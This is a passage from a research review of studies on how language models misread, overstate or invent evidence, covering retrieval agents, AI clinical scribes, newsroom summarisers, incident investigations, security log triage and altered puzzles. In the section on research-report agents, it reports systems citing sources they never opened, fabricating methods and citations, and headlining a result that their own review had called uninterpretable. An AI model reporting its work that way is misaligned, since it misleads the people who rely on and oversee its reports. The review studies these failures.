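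*Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* applied this test to all 1,248 failures with an unread paragraph. The researchers added the missing text, a single paragraph in 1,047 cases, and repeated the final call. With the added text, 335 answers (26.8%) matched the reference. Repeating a call can change an answer by chance, so they also repeated it with the original text, and 17 answers matched. In total, 322 answers matched only with the added text.

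The reading record shows that 45% of all failures (1,248 answers) involved missed evidence. But 913 of those answers still failed to match when the model had everything it needed. Together with the 1,510 earlier cases, about 88% of the failures either happened with all the evidence available or persisted after the researchers supplied it. The true proportion of misreadings must be lower, again because of the strict matching rule. Even so, when failures are sorted by the first check they fail, the sorting can identify a real fault and miss others.

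Letting the model choose the extra reading worked about half as well. When it could open up to two more paragraphs after a known failure, it corrected 174 of the 1,248 wrong answers. In practice, nobody knows which answers are wrong, so the researchers also offered extra reading on all 6,000 questions. This corrected 211 answers but made 83 correct answers wrong.

In some other settings, supplying the evidence solves far more of the problem. *Toward Agentic Retrieval-Augmented Generation for Enterprise Retail Workflows over Heterogeneous Data Sources* (2026) reports that its system answered 97% to 99% of questions about retail data correctly once it had the right evidence, so nearly all its errors came from earlier steps. In *NexSight* (2026), a test on long videos, a model that received the relevant frames solved 101 of the 145 tasks that one agent had failed. However, the model and the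 agent had different instructions and computing budgets, so the frames may not account for the whole improvement. The figure in the Wikipedia study was probably low because its models were small and still had to link several facts after receiving the text.

When researchers supply only the needed text, they also remove everything that might distract the model, so a right answer in this test doesn't always mean that the model had missed the passage. The distraction can be substantial. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, *Evidence-Inference Reconstruction* found that both models scored about six points lower on word overlap when given all ten paragraphs than when they answered from the ones they had chosen to open. Adding the missing text to what the model has already read, as this study did, is therefore a cleaner test than supplying the missing text alone.

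A wrong answer is also ambiguous, because models may use a passage less well when they didn't ask for it. *Before Reasoning Can Fail* (Roh and Han, 2026) studied agents on the same three collections of questions. Each search returned short snippets, and the agent could then open the full passages. GPT-5-mini, at its lowest reasoning setting, often answered from the snippets alone. Roh and Han added a rule that rejected any answer until the agent had opened at least one passage. On 617 MuSiQue questions where it had previously opened none, accuracy rose from 22.5% to about 37%.

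They then tried pasting the top search result into the conversation whenever the agent was about to answer without reading. This worked much less well than making the agent open a passage itself.

| GPT-5-mini, lowest reasoning setting | No intervention | Agent must open a passage | Software pastes in the top result |
|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | 79.6% | 82.8% | 79.5% |
| 2WikiMultiHopQA | 64.4% | 69.7% | 57.0% |
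| MuSiQue | 34.2% | 43.6% | 38.1% |

Roh and Han suggest that requesting the text makes the difference, though they don't consider this settled. Whatever the reason, a model that still fails when given the passage might have succeeded if it had opened the passage itself, so the test can undercount the errors that come from not reading.

Extra reasoning had mixed effects on whether agents read enough before answering. A higher reasoning setting made GPT-5-mini much less likely to answer without reading enough. But when the researchers gave Gemini 2.5 Flash a budget of 1,024 tokens for hidden reasoning, the share of MuSiQue questions it answered without opening anything rose by 42.6 percentage points, and it got 73 fewer of the 1,000 questions right. Apparently, the additional reasoning can lead a model to treat the snippets as enough.

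### An earlier test on five kinds of document

*Retrieving Versus Understanding Extractive Evidence in Few-Shot Learning* (Elbakian and Carton, 2025) used a fuller version of the test on GPT-4 and Gemini 1.5 Pro. Both models are now several generations old, so the method is more interesting than the exact percentages.

Each model received a document and had to quote the evidence for its decision, then give the decision itself, for example whether a scientific abstract supports a claim. Human annotators had already marked the evidence that mattered. For every wrong decision, the researchers checked whether the model had quoted most of the marked evidence. They also checked whether it decided correctly when the prompt included that evidence. The two checks divide the errors into four groups:

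- **Missing evidence:** the model hadn't quoted the marked evidence, and decided correctly when it received it.
- **Unexplained:** it hadn't quoted the evidence, and was still wrong when it received it.
- **Confounding evidence:** it had quoted the evidence, but decided correctly only when the prompt pointed it out. The researchers infer that other passages had misled it.
- **Misinterpretation:** it had quoted the evidence, and was still wrong when the prompt pointed it out.

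The table combines the errors of both models.

| Dataset and task | Errors | Missing evidence | Unexplained | Confounding evidence | Misinterpretation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiRC: questions about short passages | 78 | 14% | 27% | 18% | 41% |
| SciFact: claims checked against abstracts | 98 | 14% | 17% | 55% | 13% |
| WikiAttack: personal attacks in comments | 165 | 3% | 5% | 40% | 52% |
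| HealthFC: health claims checked against studies | 109 | 59% | 21% | 12% | 8% |
| Evidence Inference: comparisons of treatments | 57 | 35% | 21% | 16% | 28% |

On the first three datasets, most errors came after the model had quoted the right evidence, and on the last two, after it had overlooked that evidence. This split does not fully separate misinterpreted evidence from missed evidence. Most SciFact errors are in the confounding group, since the models could interpret the evidence once the prompt pointed it out. HealthFC is the only dataset where missed evidence explains most errors, and that majority is due to GPT-4, with missed evidence accounting for 73% of its errors there and 44% of Gemini's.

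The results for SciFact and WikiAttack are also less clear than the group names suggest. Some of their documents contain no evidence, because the abstract doesn't settle the claim or the comment isn't an attack. A model can't overlook evidence that doesn't exist, so its errors on these documents probably fall in the two right-hand groups. When GPT-4 was wrong on WikiAttack, its quotations covered 92% of the marked evidence on average, but only 18% of what it quoted was marked. This suggests that GPT-4 often mistook harmless comments for attacks. Supplying the marked evidence can't test such cases fairly, because an empty list of evidence makes the answer nearly obvious.

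Evidence that a model overlooks may not have been necessary either. Elbakian and Carton took the HealthFC documents where GPT-4 had overlooked the marked passages, deleted those passages and asked again. GPT-4 decided correctly in about two-thirds of these cases, so the documents usually contained enough other evidence. The reliability of testing a model by supplying a passage therefore depends on whether the labels correctly identify the passage it needs.

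### Agents that write research reports

All these tests have short answers, which leave far less room for invention than a long report does. In *How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (Fei, Liu and colleagues, 2026), eight AI systems each carried out 100 research tasks, from forming a hypothesis to reviewing their own finished report. An AI judge compared each report with the code, logs and data behind it, and its findings became 12,712 failure labels of 45 types. The systems could search for literature and generate new data, so the evidence base was not closed, but the judge could check much of each report against the system's own files.

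Hallucinated evidence accounts for 211 labels, or 1.7% of the total. Each report can receive a given type of label only once, so 211 of the 800 reports, or 26%, received this one. The number ranged from 13 of 100 reports for GLM-5.2 to 61 of 100 for GPT-5-mini. A separate type for fabricated methods and citations applied to 39% of reports.

The share of reports is the better measure, because the total number of labels depends partly on the judge's instructions. Fei and colleagues told it to find 25 to 40 issues per run, with a minimum for each stage of the research, and an automatic check sent back analyses that fell short. A judge with such a quota will find many minor faults, which makes any single type look rare. On a sample of 50 runs, the judge agreed well with human experts overall, but the researchers don't report its agreement on each type.

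Hallucinated evidence includes not only fabricated data but also data whose origin can't be traced. In a report comparing companies' environmental and social ratings, the system cited a Volkswagen web page as its primary source for six ratings, but according to its log, it never opened that address. The citation is false, but the ratings could have been invented, remembered from training or copied from a search result.

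Far more often, the system had the evidence against its conclusion but didn't act on it. *Treating the Symptom, Missing the Cause* (2026) found that agents that run experiments to reach a diagnosis also usually saw the deciding evidence but often failed to use it. In the audit of research agents, 82.5% of reports contained a serious flaw that the system had identified in its own review but not corrected. One system reported that a simple model for predicting the energy use of heating and cooling equipment had beaten a neural network by 22.4%. In its review, the system noted that the neural network was almost certainly broken and called the result "uninterpretable", but it still opened the abstract with the 22.4% advantage.

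## Statements that go beyond the source: clinical notes, news reporting and incident reports

When a model writes prose from its sources, somebody has to check every sentence, because a note on a doctor's consultation can be accurate for 28 sentences and wrong in the 29th. These checks find many sentences that go a little further than the source. For example, the model may describe a test the doctor planned as already done, or state a senator's opinion as fact. Researchers disagree about whether to call such a sentence an invention, since it is partly true to the source and partly the model's own addition.

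### Clinical notes, sentence by sentence

In *A framework to assess clinical safety and hallucination rates of LLMs*, Asgari, Montaña-Brown and colleagues (2025) describe what they believe is the largest manual check of notes written by a language model. They ran 18 experiments with different prompts and procedures, nearly all on GPT-4. Each experiment produced notes on 25 consultations. Most of the transcripts came from PriMock57, a public set of consultations between real clinicians and actors playing patients. Fifty doctors compared the 12,999 sentences in the notes with the transcripts, and the 49,590 sentences in the transcripts with the notes. Two doctors checked each note, and a senior clinician settled disagreements.

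They found hallucinations, meaning statements the transcript didn't support, in 191 note sentences (1.47%). Asgari and colleagues divided these into four types.

| Type | Sentences | What the model did | Closest error in the warehouse scheme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fabrication | 82 | Added information that the transcript doesn't contain | Fabrication |
| Negation | 56 | Denied a clinically relevant fact | Semantic misreading |
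| Contextual | 33 | Mixed up unrelated topics | Semantic misreading |
| Causality | 20 | Gave a cause for a condition without explicit support | Overstatement |

Fabrication is the largest type, at 43%, but most hallucinations belong to the other three types, which mostly distort something that somebody did say. The doctors also found 1,712 transcript sentences (3.45%) that the notes should have covered and didn't. Asgari and colleagues stress that hallucinations were more dangerous, since 44% of them could have changed the patient's diagnosis or treatment, compared with 17% of omissions. But omissions were so much more common that there were 286 dangerous omissions and 84 dangerous hallucinations.

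The 1.47% rate sounds very low partly because it is a share of sentences. The average note had about 29 sentences, so there were about 42 hallucinated sentences for every 100 notes. A study that counted notes with at least one error could report a rate many times higher for the same text. *MEDAI-LLM-SUMM*, a checklist for reporting studies of medical summaries, gives a range of published hallucination rates from 1.47%, the figure from this study, to 61.6%.

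The experiments behind this average also differed widely. In one, GPT-4 extracted a list of facts from the transcript before writing the note. The extra step was meant to make the notes more precise, but the experiment produced 54 hallucinations, more than a quarter of the total, compared with nine in a similar experiment without it. This may be because a list of facts loses context, such as who said something or whether it was only a possibility. Another prompt told the model to include all important negative findings and to write "unknown" where the transcript gave no answer. The 25 notes written with that prompt contained one dangerous hallucination.

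All the researchers worked for Tortus AI, and their baseline prompts came from its product. In a small comparison, clinicians' own notes contained slightly more hallucinations than the model's, but fewer omissions. The GPT-4 version they used dates from June 2023, so newer products are a better guide to what patients' records contain now.

### Errors in commercial scribes

An AI scribe is software that drafts the clinical note from a consultation, usually by listening to it. In *One note in three*, Fox, Markham and colleagues (2026) tested three unnamed commercial scribes on 142 consultations, including all 57 in PriMock57. Claude Opus 5 searched the 565 resulting notes for errors and proposed 5,898 that seemed important enough to check. Two models from different developers then tried to refute each one, and a third settled disagreements. Only 618 findings survived, but 177 of the notes (31.3%)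 had at least one.

Some of the errors are inventions. When a patient's name was inaudible, one scribe inserted "Gemzar", the brand name of a chemotherapy drug. In a consultation about chest pain, the patient's answer about allergies was inaudible, and the note recorded an aspirin allergy. That error could lead a hospital to withhold aspirin from a patient having a heart attack.

The scribes in this test had no access to a patient record, which in a real clinic would often supply the name, sex and date. Excluding the invented identities and dates, the share of notes with an error falls to 24.8%.

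Many other errors start from something in the conversation:

- The patient still had to arrange a heart tracing with reception, and the note recorded it as performed that day.
- A doctor offered a choice between two antibiotics, and the note listed both as prescribed.
- A doctor mentioned a thumb splint and immediately changed it to a wrist brace. The note recorded the splint as applied.
- On a telephone call, a doctor said that an examination would be normal at this point but wasn't possible. The note had a physical examination section that described the patient's rash.

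The last example belongs to a group of 42 findings from ten consultations. Fox and colleagues count an error again if another search finds it, and they estimate that these 42 findings represent about 13 separate errors. The splint accounts for 11 findings, all from one consultation. The counts show which kinds of error occur but are a poor measure of how often each kind occurs.

The total also depends heavily on how strictly the reviewers judged. Fox and colleagues gave one model the same 1,295 proposed errors under two instructions. When they told it to reject any it could defensibly refute, it confirmed 9.3%. When they asked it to review the notes as an informal reader would before signing them, it confirmed 79.0%. The share of notes with at least one confirmed error rose from 27.8% to 96.5%.

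Strict review doesn't remove all kinds of error equally. In the full set, the search for fabricated content supplied 6.7% of the proposed errors but 15.7% of the confirmed ones. Plans and possibilities written as done or definite went the other way, from 9.4% to 4.0%. A reviewer can settle whether a name is in the transcript by looking, while a slightly too definite statement usually has some defence. A strict standard therefore makes invention look more common, and overstatement rarer, than a lenient one would. (About a quarter of the proposed errors came from an open search with no assigned category, so these shares are approximate.)

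Two clinicians checked samples of the results without knowing which errors the models had confirmed. They upheld 32 of 33 confirmed errors, but also accepted all 13 they saw that the models had rejected. Either the strict standard excludes many real errors, or clinicians tend to accept any error pointed out to them. The first explanation seems at least partly right, in which case 31.3% is too low by ordinary clinical standards.

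Ontario's auditor general published a rougher test in May 2026. According to Canadian Healthcare Technology's *Ontario AG finds flaws in AI scribes* (2026), 9 of 20 scribes fabricated information in simulated consultations, such as a therapy referral that nobody had mentioned, and 12 recorded a different drug from the one prescribed. The C.D. Howe Institute (2026) adds that 30% of the vendors had incomplete notes or omissions, and that the results cover tools in use up to summer 2025. Because these figures count a scribe that made one mistake the same as one that made a mistake in every note, they can't show which error was more frequent.

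### Inference or invention?

A clinical note is supposed to interpret the conversation to some extent. If a patient describes pain "after I eat", a doctor may correctly write "postprandial pain". Vachhani, Shrisvastava and colleagues, who work for the clinical software vendor Augnito, argue in *Beyond Literal Summarization* (2026) that strict checks wrongly count many such sentences as hallucinations. They had an AI judge check notes on 100 consultations, first under a literal rule and then under a looser one.

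Under the literal rule, the judge marked as a hallucination anything that nobody had explicitly said, and the average hallucination rate was 35.2%. Under the looser rule, the judge accepted synonyms, standard phrases and medically reasonable inferences, and could look up terms in a medical database. The rate fell to 9.1%, close to the 10.4% that human reviewers found.

Many of these corrections are clearly right. In the sample consultation, for example, the patient takes Zestril and the note calls it lisinopril, the drug's generic name. The literal judge marked this as a hallucination.

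The diagnosis in the same note is much less clear. The patient has stomach pain and has taken ibuprofen almost daily for six months. The doctor says they will "need to do some tests", orders one for a bacterium that causes ulcers, and never names a disease. The note's assessment begins with "Peptic ulcer disease". Vachhani and colleagues count this as a valid inference, and it is valid as a suspicion. But it is overstatement under the warehouse scheme, because the note gives it as the diagnosis, without "possible" or "suspected", before anyone has seen a test result.

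The sample note also contains a mistake that the published comparison doesn't mention. The patient says he smoked for about fifteen years, but the note records a "15 pack-year history". Pack-years are the number of packs smoked per day multiplied by the number of years, and he never said how much he smoked. Such errors are easy to miss, probably because they read like ordinary translations into medical language.

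The close match between 9.1% and 10.4% also supports the looser rule less than it seems to, because two reviewers can mark the same share of statements without marking the same ones. The paper thanks only one doctor for checking the notes. The looser rule is probably closer to what a doctor would call an error, but it can also allow a guess that is stated as a finding in the note.

### TikTok in the newsroom

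Journalists face a stricter rule than doctors, because they are expected to say where each claim came from. Hagar, Agustianto and Diakopoulos (2025), in *Not Wrong, But Untrue*, tested how well three AI tools work under this rule. They collected 300 documents about the legal fight over banning TikTok in the United States: 150 news articles, 145 legal documents and five academic papers. The collection is about the size of a small or medium investigative project.

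The broadest of their five prompts asked for the main arguments for a ban, and the most specific asked for the arguments in one Supreme Court case point by point, with testimony, data and page numbers. They ran each prompt with 10, 100 and 300 documents, except in ChatGPT, which accepted at most 100. One researcher compared each of the 40 responses with the documents sentence by sentence, and recorded the type of each hallucination and whether it was mild, moderate or alarming.

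| Tool | How it used the documents | Responses | Responses with a hallucination | Average number in those responses |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT (GPT-5) | Searched the uploaded files | 10 | 4 (40%) | 1.5 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | Received all of them in the prompt | 15 | 6 (40%) | 4 |
| NotebookLM | Searched them and cited passages | 15 | 2 (13%) | 3 |

(The results section of the paper swaps the number of responses for ChatGPT and Gemini. The numbers here follow its description of the method.)

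The twelve faulty responses contained about 36 hallucinations, about 24 of them in six Gemini responses. A single reader found this pattern in only a few responses, so it shows the kinds of error a journalist may encounter but is weak evidence of how often they occur. Hagar and colleagues call their findings directional for a similar reason.

Hardly any of the errors fitted the existing categories, such as wrong numbers or dates, so most went under "miscellaneous". Hagar and colleagues call the common pattern interpretive overconfidence: the model adds analysis that the documents don't support and presents it as supported. It took two main forms.

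In the first, the model described the documents themselves. It might call an article "written for a general audience" or a court filing "intended for legal practitioners". Both descriptions are plausible and may be true, but nothing in the documents supports them. One of the five prompts asked for a summary of the "top 5 comprehensive documents", wording that may encourage a model to describe each document.

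The second form is loss of attribution, which Hagar and colleagues call attribution drift. At a hearing, a senator gave an opinion about the dangers of TikTok, and the model reported the danger as uncontested fact. Sometimes the model hedged with a phrase like "is seen as" but still didn't name the person who held the view.

When a summary leaves out the speaker's name, the reader also loses the best means of judging the claim. In the warehouse file, the only evidence that the boards over the side window were still in place is Lena Moss's statement. If the summary reads "Moss says that the boards were still in place", the owner can ask when she looked and whether anyone else did, but "The boards were still in place" gives the owner no reason to ask. By leaving out her name, the model overstates its evidence, and the reader is likely to trust the claim too much.

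Hagar and colleagues conclude that models "don't invent facts; they invent interpretations". Their results don't quite support this. Several of the 36 errors, a noticeable share, contained fabricated quotations, which count as invented evidence under almost any definition. ChatGPT also presented a possible ban as retaliation for Chinese policy, a claim absent from the document it cited. Most of the errors, however, weren't inventions of this kind.

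They also advise newsrooms that the choice of tool matters more than the wording of the prompt, and they credit NotebookLM's citations for its lower hallucination rate. But NotebookLM and Gemini differ by only four faulty responses out of 15, which could easily be chance, and the prompt appears to have mattered a great deal. One of the five prompts asked for a comparison of the Supreme Court's opinion with a *Washington Post* article, and ChatGPT and Gemini hallucinated on it however many documents they were given. That prompt accounts for five of their ten faulty responses. Comparing two documents requires more interpretation than extracting facts from them, so the model has more opportunity to make claims the documents don't support.

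### Closing a case that the evidence leaves open

Interpretation is riskiest when the documents don't settle the main question. Bi and colleagues chose accident and defect investigations because many officially end with the cause undetermined, and those findings provide a standard for when a model should refuse to reach a conclusion.

The model receives a question about the cause, a short brief, a few opening records and a list of titles for the rest of the file. It can request up to 12 items per turn for up to 15 turns. It must then declare the case closed and state the cause, or declare it not closed and say what is missing. The main test has 64 cases. The official report established the cause in 23 of them and left it open in 41. (The server outages are not among the 64, because they had no official report to compare with.)

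This gives two separate measures. The first is whether the model closes a case that the investigators left open. The second is overstatement, which a judge model assesses from the final answer.

In one British case, a man fell from a departing train. Camera footage showed that his coat was trapped in the door, so the case should be closed, and all three models in the published comparison named the coat. But Gemini 3.8 Flash also explained why the driver hadn't seen him, presenting the file's cautious remarks about sunlight and the contrast of the driver's monitor as the established reason. In the same case, the untrained small model, Qwen3.5-9B, cited six items it had never opened, two of which didn't exist.

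An American case about a small aircraft illustrates the first measure. The plane failed to climb on two attempts, and on the third it hit trees. A test after the accident found one weak cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of engine power for undetermined reasons. Qwen treated the cylinder reading as proof of engine failure and closed the case. Gemini reported the loss of power and wrote that its mechanical cause could not be determined, but still closed the case. Gemini's answer is almost the same as the official finding, but it counts as wrong because the investigators were looking for the cause of the power loss. Some of the wrongly closed cases may therefore reflect a disagreement about which question the model had to answer.

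| Model | Undetermined cases left open | Answers overstated, judged by GPT-6 Sol | Answers overstated, judged by Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 19% | 97% | 81% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 59% | 91% | 55% |
| Qwen3.5-9B, trained on examples | 94% | 35% | 11% |
| GPT-6 Sol | 85% | not judged | 5% |

The measured rate of overstatement depends heavily on which model judges the answers. Bi and colleagues gave 50 answers from other models to GPT-6 Sol, Sonnet and a third judge, Grok 4.7. GPT-6 Sol rated 70% of them as overstated, Grok 72% and Sonnet 28%. The rate reported earlier for Gemini came from GPT-6 Sol, the stricter of the first two. By all three judges' ratings, the trained models overstated far less than the untrained ones.

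The 5% for GPT-6 Sol is the least certain figure in the table. Only the most lenient judge assessed it, since a model can't fairly judge its own answers. As the study's teacher model, GPT-6 Sol had also written the example investigations used for training, with access to the official findings. It didn't see those findings during the test, but the reference answers given to the judge included its earlier conclusions on the same cases. It probably overstates less than Gemini, which scored 55% with the same judge, but a stricter judge would probably have given it a rate well above 5%.

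The training used 545 of the teacher's investigations, including many that ended without a conclusion. It made the small model much more careful but hardly any better at finding causes. GPT-6 Sol judged that Qwen named the right cause in 54% of its answers before training and 56% after. The share of Qwen's causal claims that were supported by evidence it had read and cited rose from 26% to 78%. When Bi and colleagues left the unresolved cases out of the training, the model never left a case open and overstated 84% of its answers.

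Some of the improvement comes from the model making fewer causal claims. After training, 27% of its answers made none and so had little to overstate. Among the answers that did make a causal claim, about 48% still overstated it. The model also closed only 45% of the cases that it should have closed. When it left a case open, it named the specific missing evidence only about a third of the time, so a user would often not know which record to look for next. Gemini always named the missing evidence.

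Leaving the right cases open doesn't prove that a model has weighed the evidence. Most of the aviation and vehicle cases in the collection are officially undetermined, while most cases from the other transport and chemical-safety boards have a known cause. A rule based only on each case's source would score 83.0 on the study's measure of correct closing, compared with 79.3 for Gemini.

Bi and colleagues took 23 cases that should be closed and removed the key evidence for the conclusion. For comparison, they removed the same number of other items from another copy of each file. The trained model closed 52% of the comparison files and 26% of the files without the key evidence. Gemini closed 100% and 93%, respectively. The remaining evidence may have been enough in some cases, and 23 is a small sample. Even so, whether Gemini stated a cause seems to have depended very little on whether the file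 still contained the main evidence for it.

### Sorting an unsupported gloss

A gloss is an explanation or characterisation that the writer adds to the source. These studies differ in how they treat a gloss that the source doesn't support.

| Study | How it treats an unsupported gloss |
|---|---|
| Asgari and colleagues | A hallucination. It is a causality error if it supplies an unstated cause, and usually a fabrication otherwise |
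| Fox and colleagues | An addition if the note reports an examination that didn't happen, but a wrong output if it reports a planned test as done |
| Vachhani and colleagues | Supported if a trained clinician could reasonably infer it, and otherwise a hallucination |
| Hagar and colleagues | A hallucination, but one of interpretation and not of fact |
| Bi and colleagues | An overstatement if the answer presents a mere suggestion as established |

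In the telephone consultation, the scribe recorded an examination of a rash that had only been discussed, and in the other case it recorded a heart tracing as completed when the test had only been discussed. Both errors turn something from the conversation into an event that hadn't happened, yet Fox and colleagues count one as added material and the other as distorted material, which is hard to reconcile.

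A workable test for telling misreading from invention is whether a reader can point to the passage a sentence came from. The model misread its evidence about the heart tracing and the rash, since both errors can be traced to a passage. The wrongly attributed danger of TikTok is also a misreading, because the senator did speak about it. The model invented the name "Gemzar", which can't be traced to any passage.

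Fox and colleagues sorted 563 of their findings into 17 groups, and this question divides those groups into three kinds. Eleven groups, with 242 findings (43%), mostly distort something in the conversation. Three groups, with 180 findings (32%), mostly leave something out. The other three, with 141 findings (25%), mostly add something with no source, and nearly two-thirds of those findings are invented names and sexes. The division is approximate because several groups are mixed. The largest, on allergies and medication, contains omissions, wrong doses and some inventions, including the aspirin allergy.

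The question has no clear answer when the model describes a document as a whole. No passage in a news article corresponds to "written for a general audience", but the article's style and vocabulary might reasonably suggest it. If the model attributes this description to the article, it has invented a statement, but if it offers the description as its own impression, it has at worst overstated weak evidence. The responses that Hagar and colleagues collected often didn't make clear which the model meant, and a journalist would have to open the article to check.

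## Familiar patterns in place of the text: attack logs and altered puzzles

A model can quote a real passage and still misread it by assuming it means what similar passages usually mean. Computer logs are easy to misread this way because they record what programs did but not why.

### False alarms in system logs

When a detector raises an alert on a company's computers, the security team searches the machines' logs, which list the files each program opened, the programs it started and the network connections it made. In *Benchmarking and Exploring the Capabilities of LLMs for Attack Investigations*, Anand, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) built a test of this work from 51 scenarios, some containing a simulated attack and others only ordinary activity. They recorded 25 in their own lab and took 26 from OpTC, a public dataset from the US defence research agency DARPA.

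In the first task, the model decides whether an alert reflects a real attack. In the other three, it looks for a particular kind of step, such as copying data off the machine. The model receives the log in pieces, quotes the key lines, explains its reasoning and rates the suspicion as low, medium or high. Only "high" counts as an alarm.

In the OpTC version of the first task, all five models caught all five attacks, but some raised many false alarms. Of 145 pieces of log from harmless scenarios, GPT-5 and GPT-5 mini each flagged 12, Llama 4 Maverick 24, Gemini 2.5 Flash 115 and Gemini 2.5 Pro 116.

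Across the four tasks, most false alarms came from only one or two models each, but 19 came from at least four. Anand and colleagues checked the models' reasoning for these 19 against the logs by hand. In 18 of them, the reasoning relied heavily on the names of files, programs or scheduled tasks. In 17, it also cited the order of events, such as which program had started which.

One of the 19 concerned a scheduled task called "clear_logs", which ran the file "DeleteArchiveSecurity.bat" with full system privileges. Gemini 2.5 Pro described the task's name as "the most damning evidence". GPT-5 wrote that the file's name "implies deletion of security log archives".

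The task, the file and the privileges are all in the log, so neither model fabricated evidence. But the names don't establish that an attacker was hiding something, since administrators also delete old logs, for example to free disk space. The models answered from what such names often mean in an attack. A check for invented log lines would not catch this pattern-matching error. The logs were also sound, unlike the output of a corrupted security tool.

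Four of the 19 alarms are debatable because they concern activity that a careful analyst might also flag, such as switching off a system's integrity checks. The only evidence that this activity was harmless is OpTC's label. The review covered only false alarms, and names may matter just as much in correct detections. Some of the real attacks in OpTC involve Mimikatz, a well-known program for stealing passwords, and a model that recognises that name is using good evidence.

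A model's explanation also doesn't prove what caused its verdict, and Anand and colleagues didn't rename any files to see whether the alarms stopped. They did run some scenarios in two formats, the original log and a condensed version with one line per action. Of 75 false alarms on these scenarios, only one occurred in both formats. The underlying events were the same, so the presentation seems to have had a large effect on what the models found suspicious. (The two formats also divided the log into different pieces, which may explain part of the difference.)

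### Stock answers to altered puzzles

A more direct test of whether a model is following a familiar pattern is to change a problem so that the familiar answer becomes wrong. *PHANTOM RECALL* (Mukhopadhyay, Baral and colleagues, 2025) turns 25 well-known logic puzzles into 149 variants whose answers differ from those of the originals.

In one of the original puzzles, three ants at the corners of a triangle each choose a direction at random. They avoid a collision only if all three go the same way, which happens in two of the eight possible combinations, so the chance of a collision is 3/4. In the variant, all the ants go clockwise, so the chance is zero. The GPT, Gemini and Claude models all answered 3/4.

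The leading models solved the original puzzles almost perfectly. On the variants, OpenAI's o3 got 59.7% right, Gemini 2.5 Pro 58.4%, Claude Sonnet 4 54.4% and the older GPT-4o 29.5%. All of these models date from May 2025 or earlier, and newer ones probably do better.

The accuracy figures don't separate stock answers from other mistakes, and some of the variants are clumsily worded. In the ant puzzle, the ants "randomly pick the clockwise direction". One model explicitly interpreted this as "randomly pick a direction", as a person might if they suspected a typo.

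In another variant, a condemned man must choose between a room "full of fireplace of raging fires", a room of armed shooters and a room of lions that haven't eaten for three days. The expected answer, which is debatable, is the first room, because the fire is in a fireplace. All three models gave a clearly worse answer: they chose the lions, on the grounds that three days without food would leave the lions dead or harmless. In the usual riddle the lions have gone years without food, so the models kept the old explanation even though the number that justified it had changed.

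Telling models to read more carefully helped a little. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues wrote a prompt instructing the model to read the problem twice and not to use memorised solutions or unstated assumptions. It raised the accuracy of five small open-weight models by 4.7 to 10.1 percentage points.

The researchers also classified the faulty reasoning steps of these small models. "Evidence misrepresentation" accounted for about a fifth of the errors in the premises, but the label covers both fabricating and distorting facts, so the figure doesn't show which was more common.

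A model can also register the changed word but reinterpret it to fit the familiar puzzle. *Reasoning Model is Stubborn* (2025) gives an altered version of the Fibonacci puzzle about how fast a pair of breeding rabbits multiplies. In this version the pair is "permanently infertile", so the number of rabbits never grows. A model trained to reason at length dismissed this reading as trivial, treated the infertility as temporary and returned to the usual sequence. A model without that training answered correctly.

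But extra reasoning usually helps. In the tests by Mukhopadhyay and colleagues, o3, which reasons before answering, solved 48 variants that GPT-4o got wrong, while GPT-4o solved only three that o3 got wrong.

### Redefined terms and planted mistakes

*When Models Ignore Definitions*, the study of semantic override, makes the conflict explicit by stating a new definition in the prompt. In Boolean algebra, AB normally means "A and B", A + B means "A or B", and A′ means "not A". In one prompt, the task was to simplify AB + A′B with AB redefined as A + B.

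- With the new definition, the expression becomes (A + B) + (A′ + B), which is always true.
- With the usual definition, it becomes "A and B, or not-A and B", which simplifies to B.

GPT-5.2 Pro and Gemini 3 Pro both answered B.

The evidence for semantic override is thin. The study tested three models on 30 logic and circuit questions, and the published percentages imply that seven of the questions redefined something. The models gave 21 answers to those seven questions and got four wrong, but the study's list of failures describes only three reversions to a usual meaning. The list also marks eight of Gemini's answers as wrong, while Gemini's overall accuracy of 80% implies six.

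One of the three reversions is also less serious than the others. A prompt defined a NAND gate, a circuit component, as one that outputs 1 only when both inputs are 1, the opposite of its normal behaviour. Claude Haiku 4.5 objected to the definition and used the standard one. This breaks the instruction, but a user who sees the objection can correct the error, whereas a silent reversion looks like an ordinary answer.

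In *Harmful Factuality*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) looked for silent corrections on a larger scale. They took 1,000 Wikipedia texts, replaced names of people, places and other things with wrong ones, and asked models to summarise or rephrase the altered texts. If a text calls Confucius an American philosopher, a faithful summary repeats the mistake.

The researchers chose the wrong names in two ways. In one, GPT-4o suggested a plausible substitute of the same type. In the other, a program added random noise to the numerical representation of the name and picked the nearest word. The table gives the results for GPT-4o.

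| Task | Source of the wrong name | Only the wrong name appears | Only the original name appears | Both appear | Neither appears |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summary | GPT-4o | 18.7% | 2.1% | 0.9% | 78.3% |
| Summary | Random noise | 10.7% | 5.4% | 0.7% | 83.3% |
| Rephrasing | GPT-4o | 51.8% | 2.3% | 1.9% | 44.0% |
| Rephrasing | Random noise | 41.6% | 10.5% | 1.6% | 46.3% |

Silent corrections look rare mainly because the summaries left out most of the names. Among the names that appeared, as either the original or the substitute, GPT-4o silently restored the original in 10% of cases in summaries when the substitute was plausible and 32% when it came from random noise. In rephrasings, it did so in 4% and 20% of cases. Random noise probably produced stranger substitutes, which are easier to recognise as mistakes.

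Some of these corrections may not come from training, because the rest of a text can reveal the right name. A passage about Confucius may still mention Chinese dynasties, for example. The automatic check tests only which names appear in the output, so it can't show where a correction came from.

When a model restores the original name, its output is factual but unfaithful to the text. The name may appear nowhere in the altered text, but a reader can still point to the sentence the model changed, so the error is better described as a misreading than an invention. A casual reader may welcome the correction, but a lawyer who asks for a summary of a flawed witness statement needs to see the flaw. A model's knowledge of the law can similarly override a legal text it is given. In *Harmful Factuality*, an instruction to use only the given text cut silent corrections in summaries by about half.

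### Connections that the prompt never listed

Some errors are much harder to classify as misreading or invention. In *Reasoning Large Language Model Errors Arise from Hallucinating Critical Problem Features*, Heyman and Zylberberg (2025) studied one such error using graph colouring. A graph is a set of points, some of which are connected. The task is to colour the points so that no two connected points have the same colour, or to say that this is impossible.

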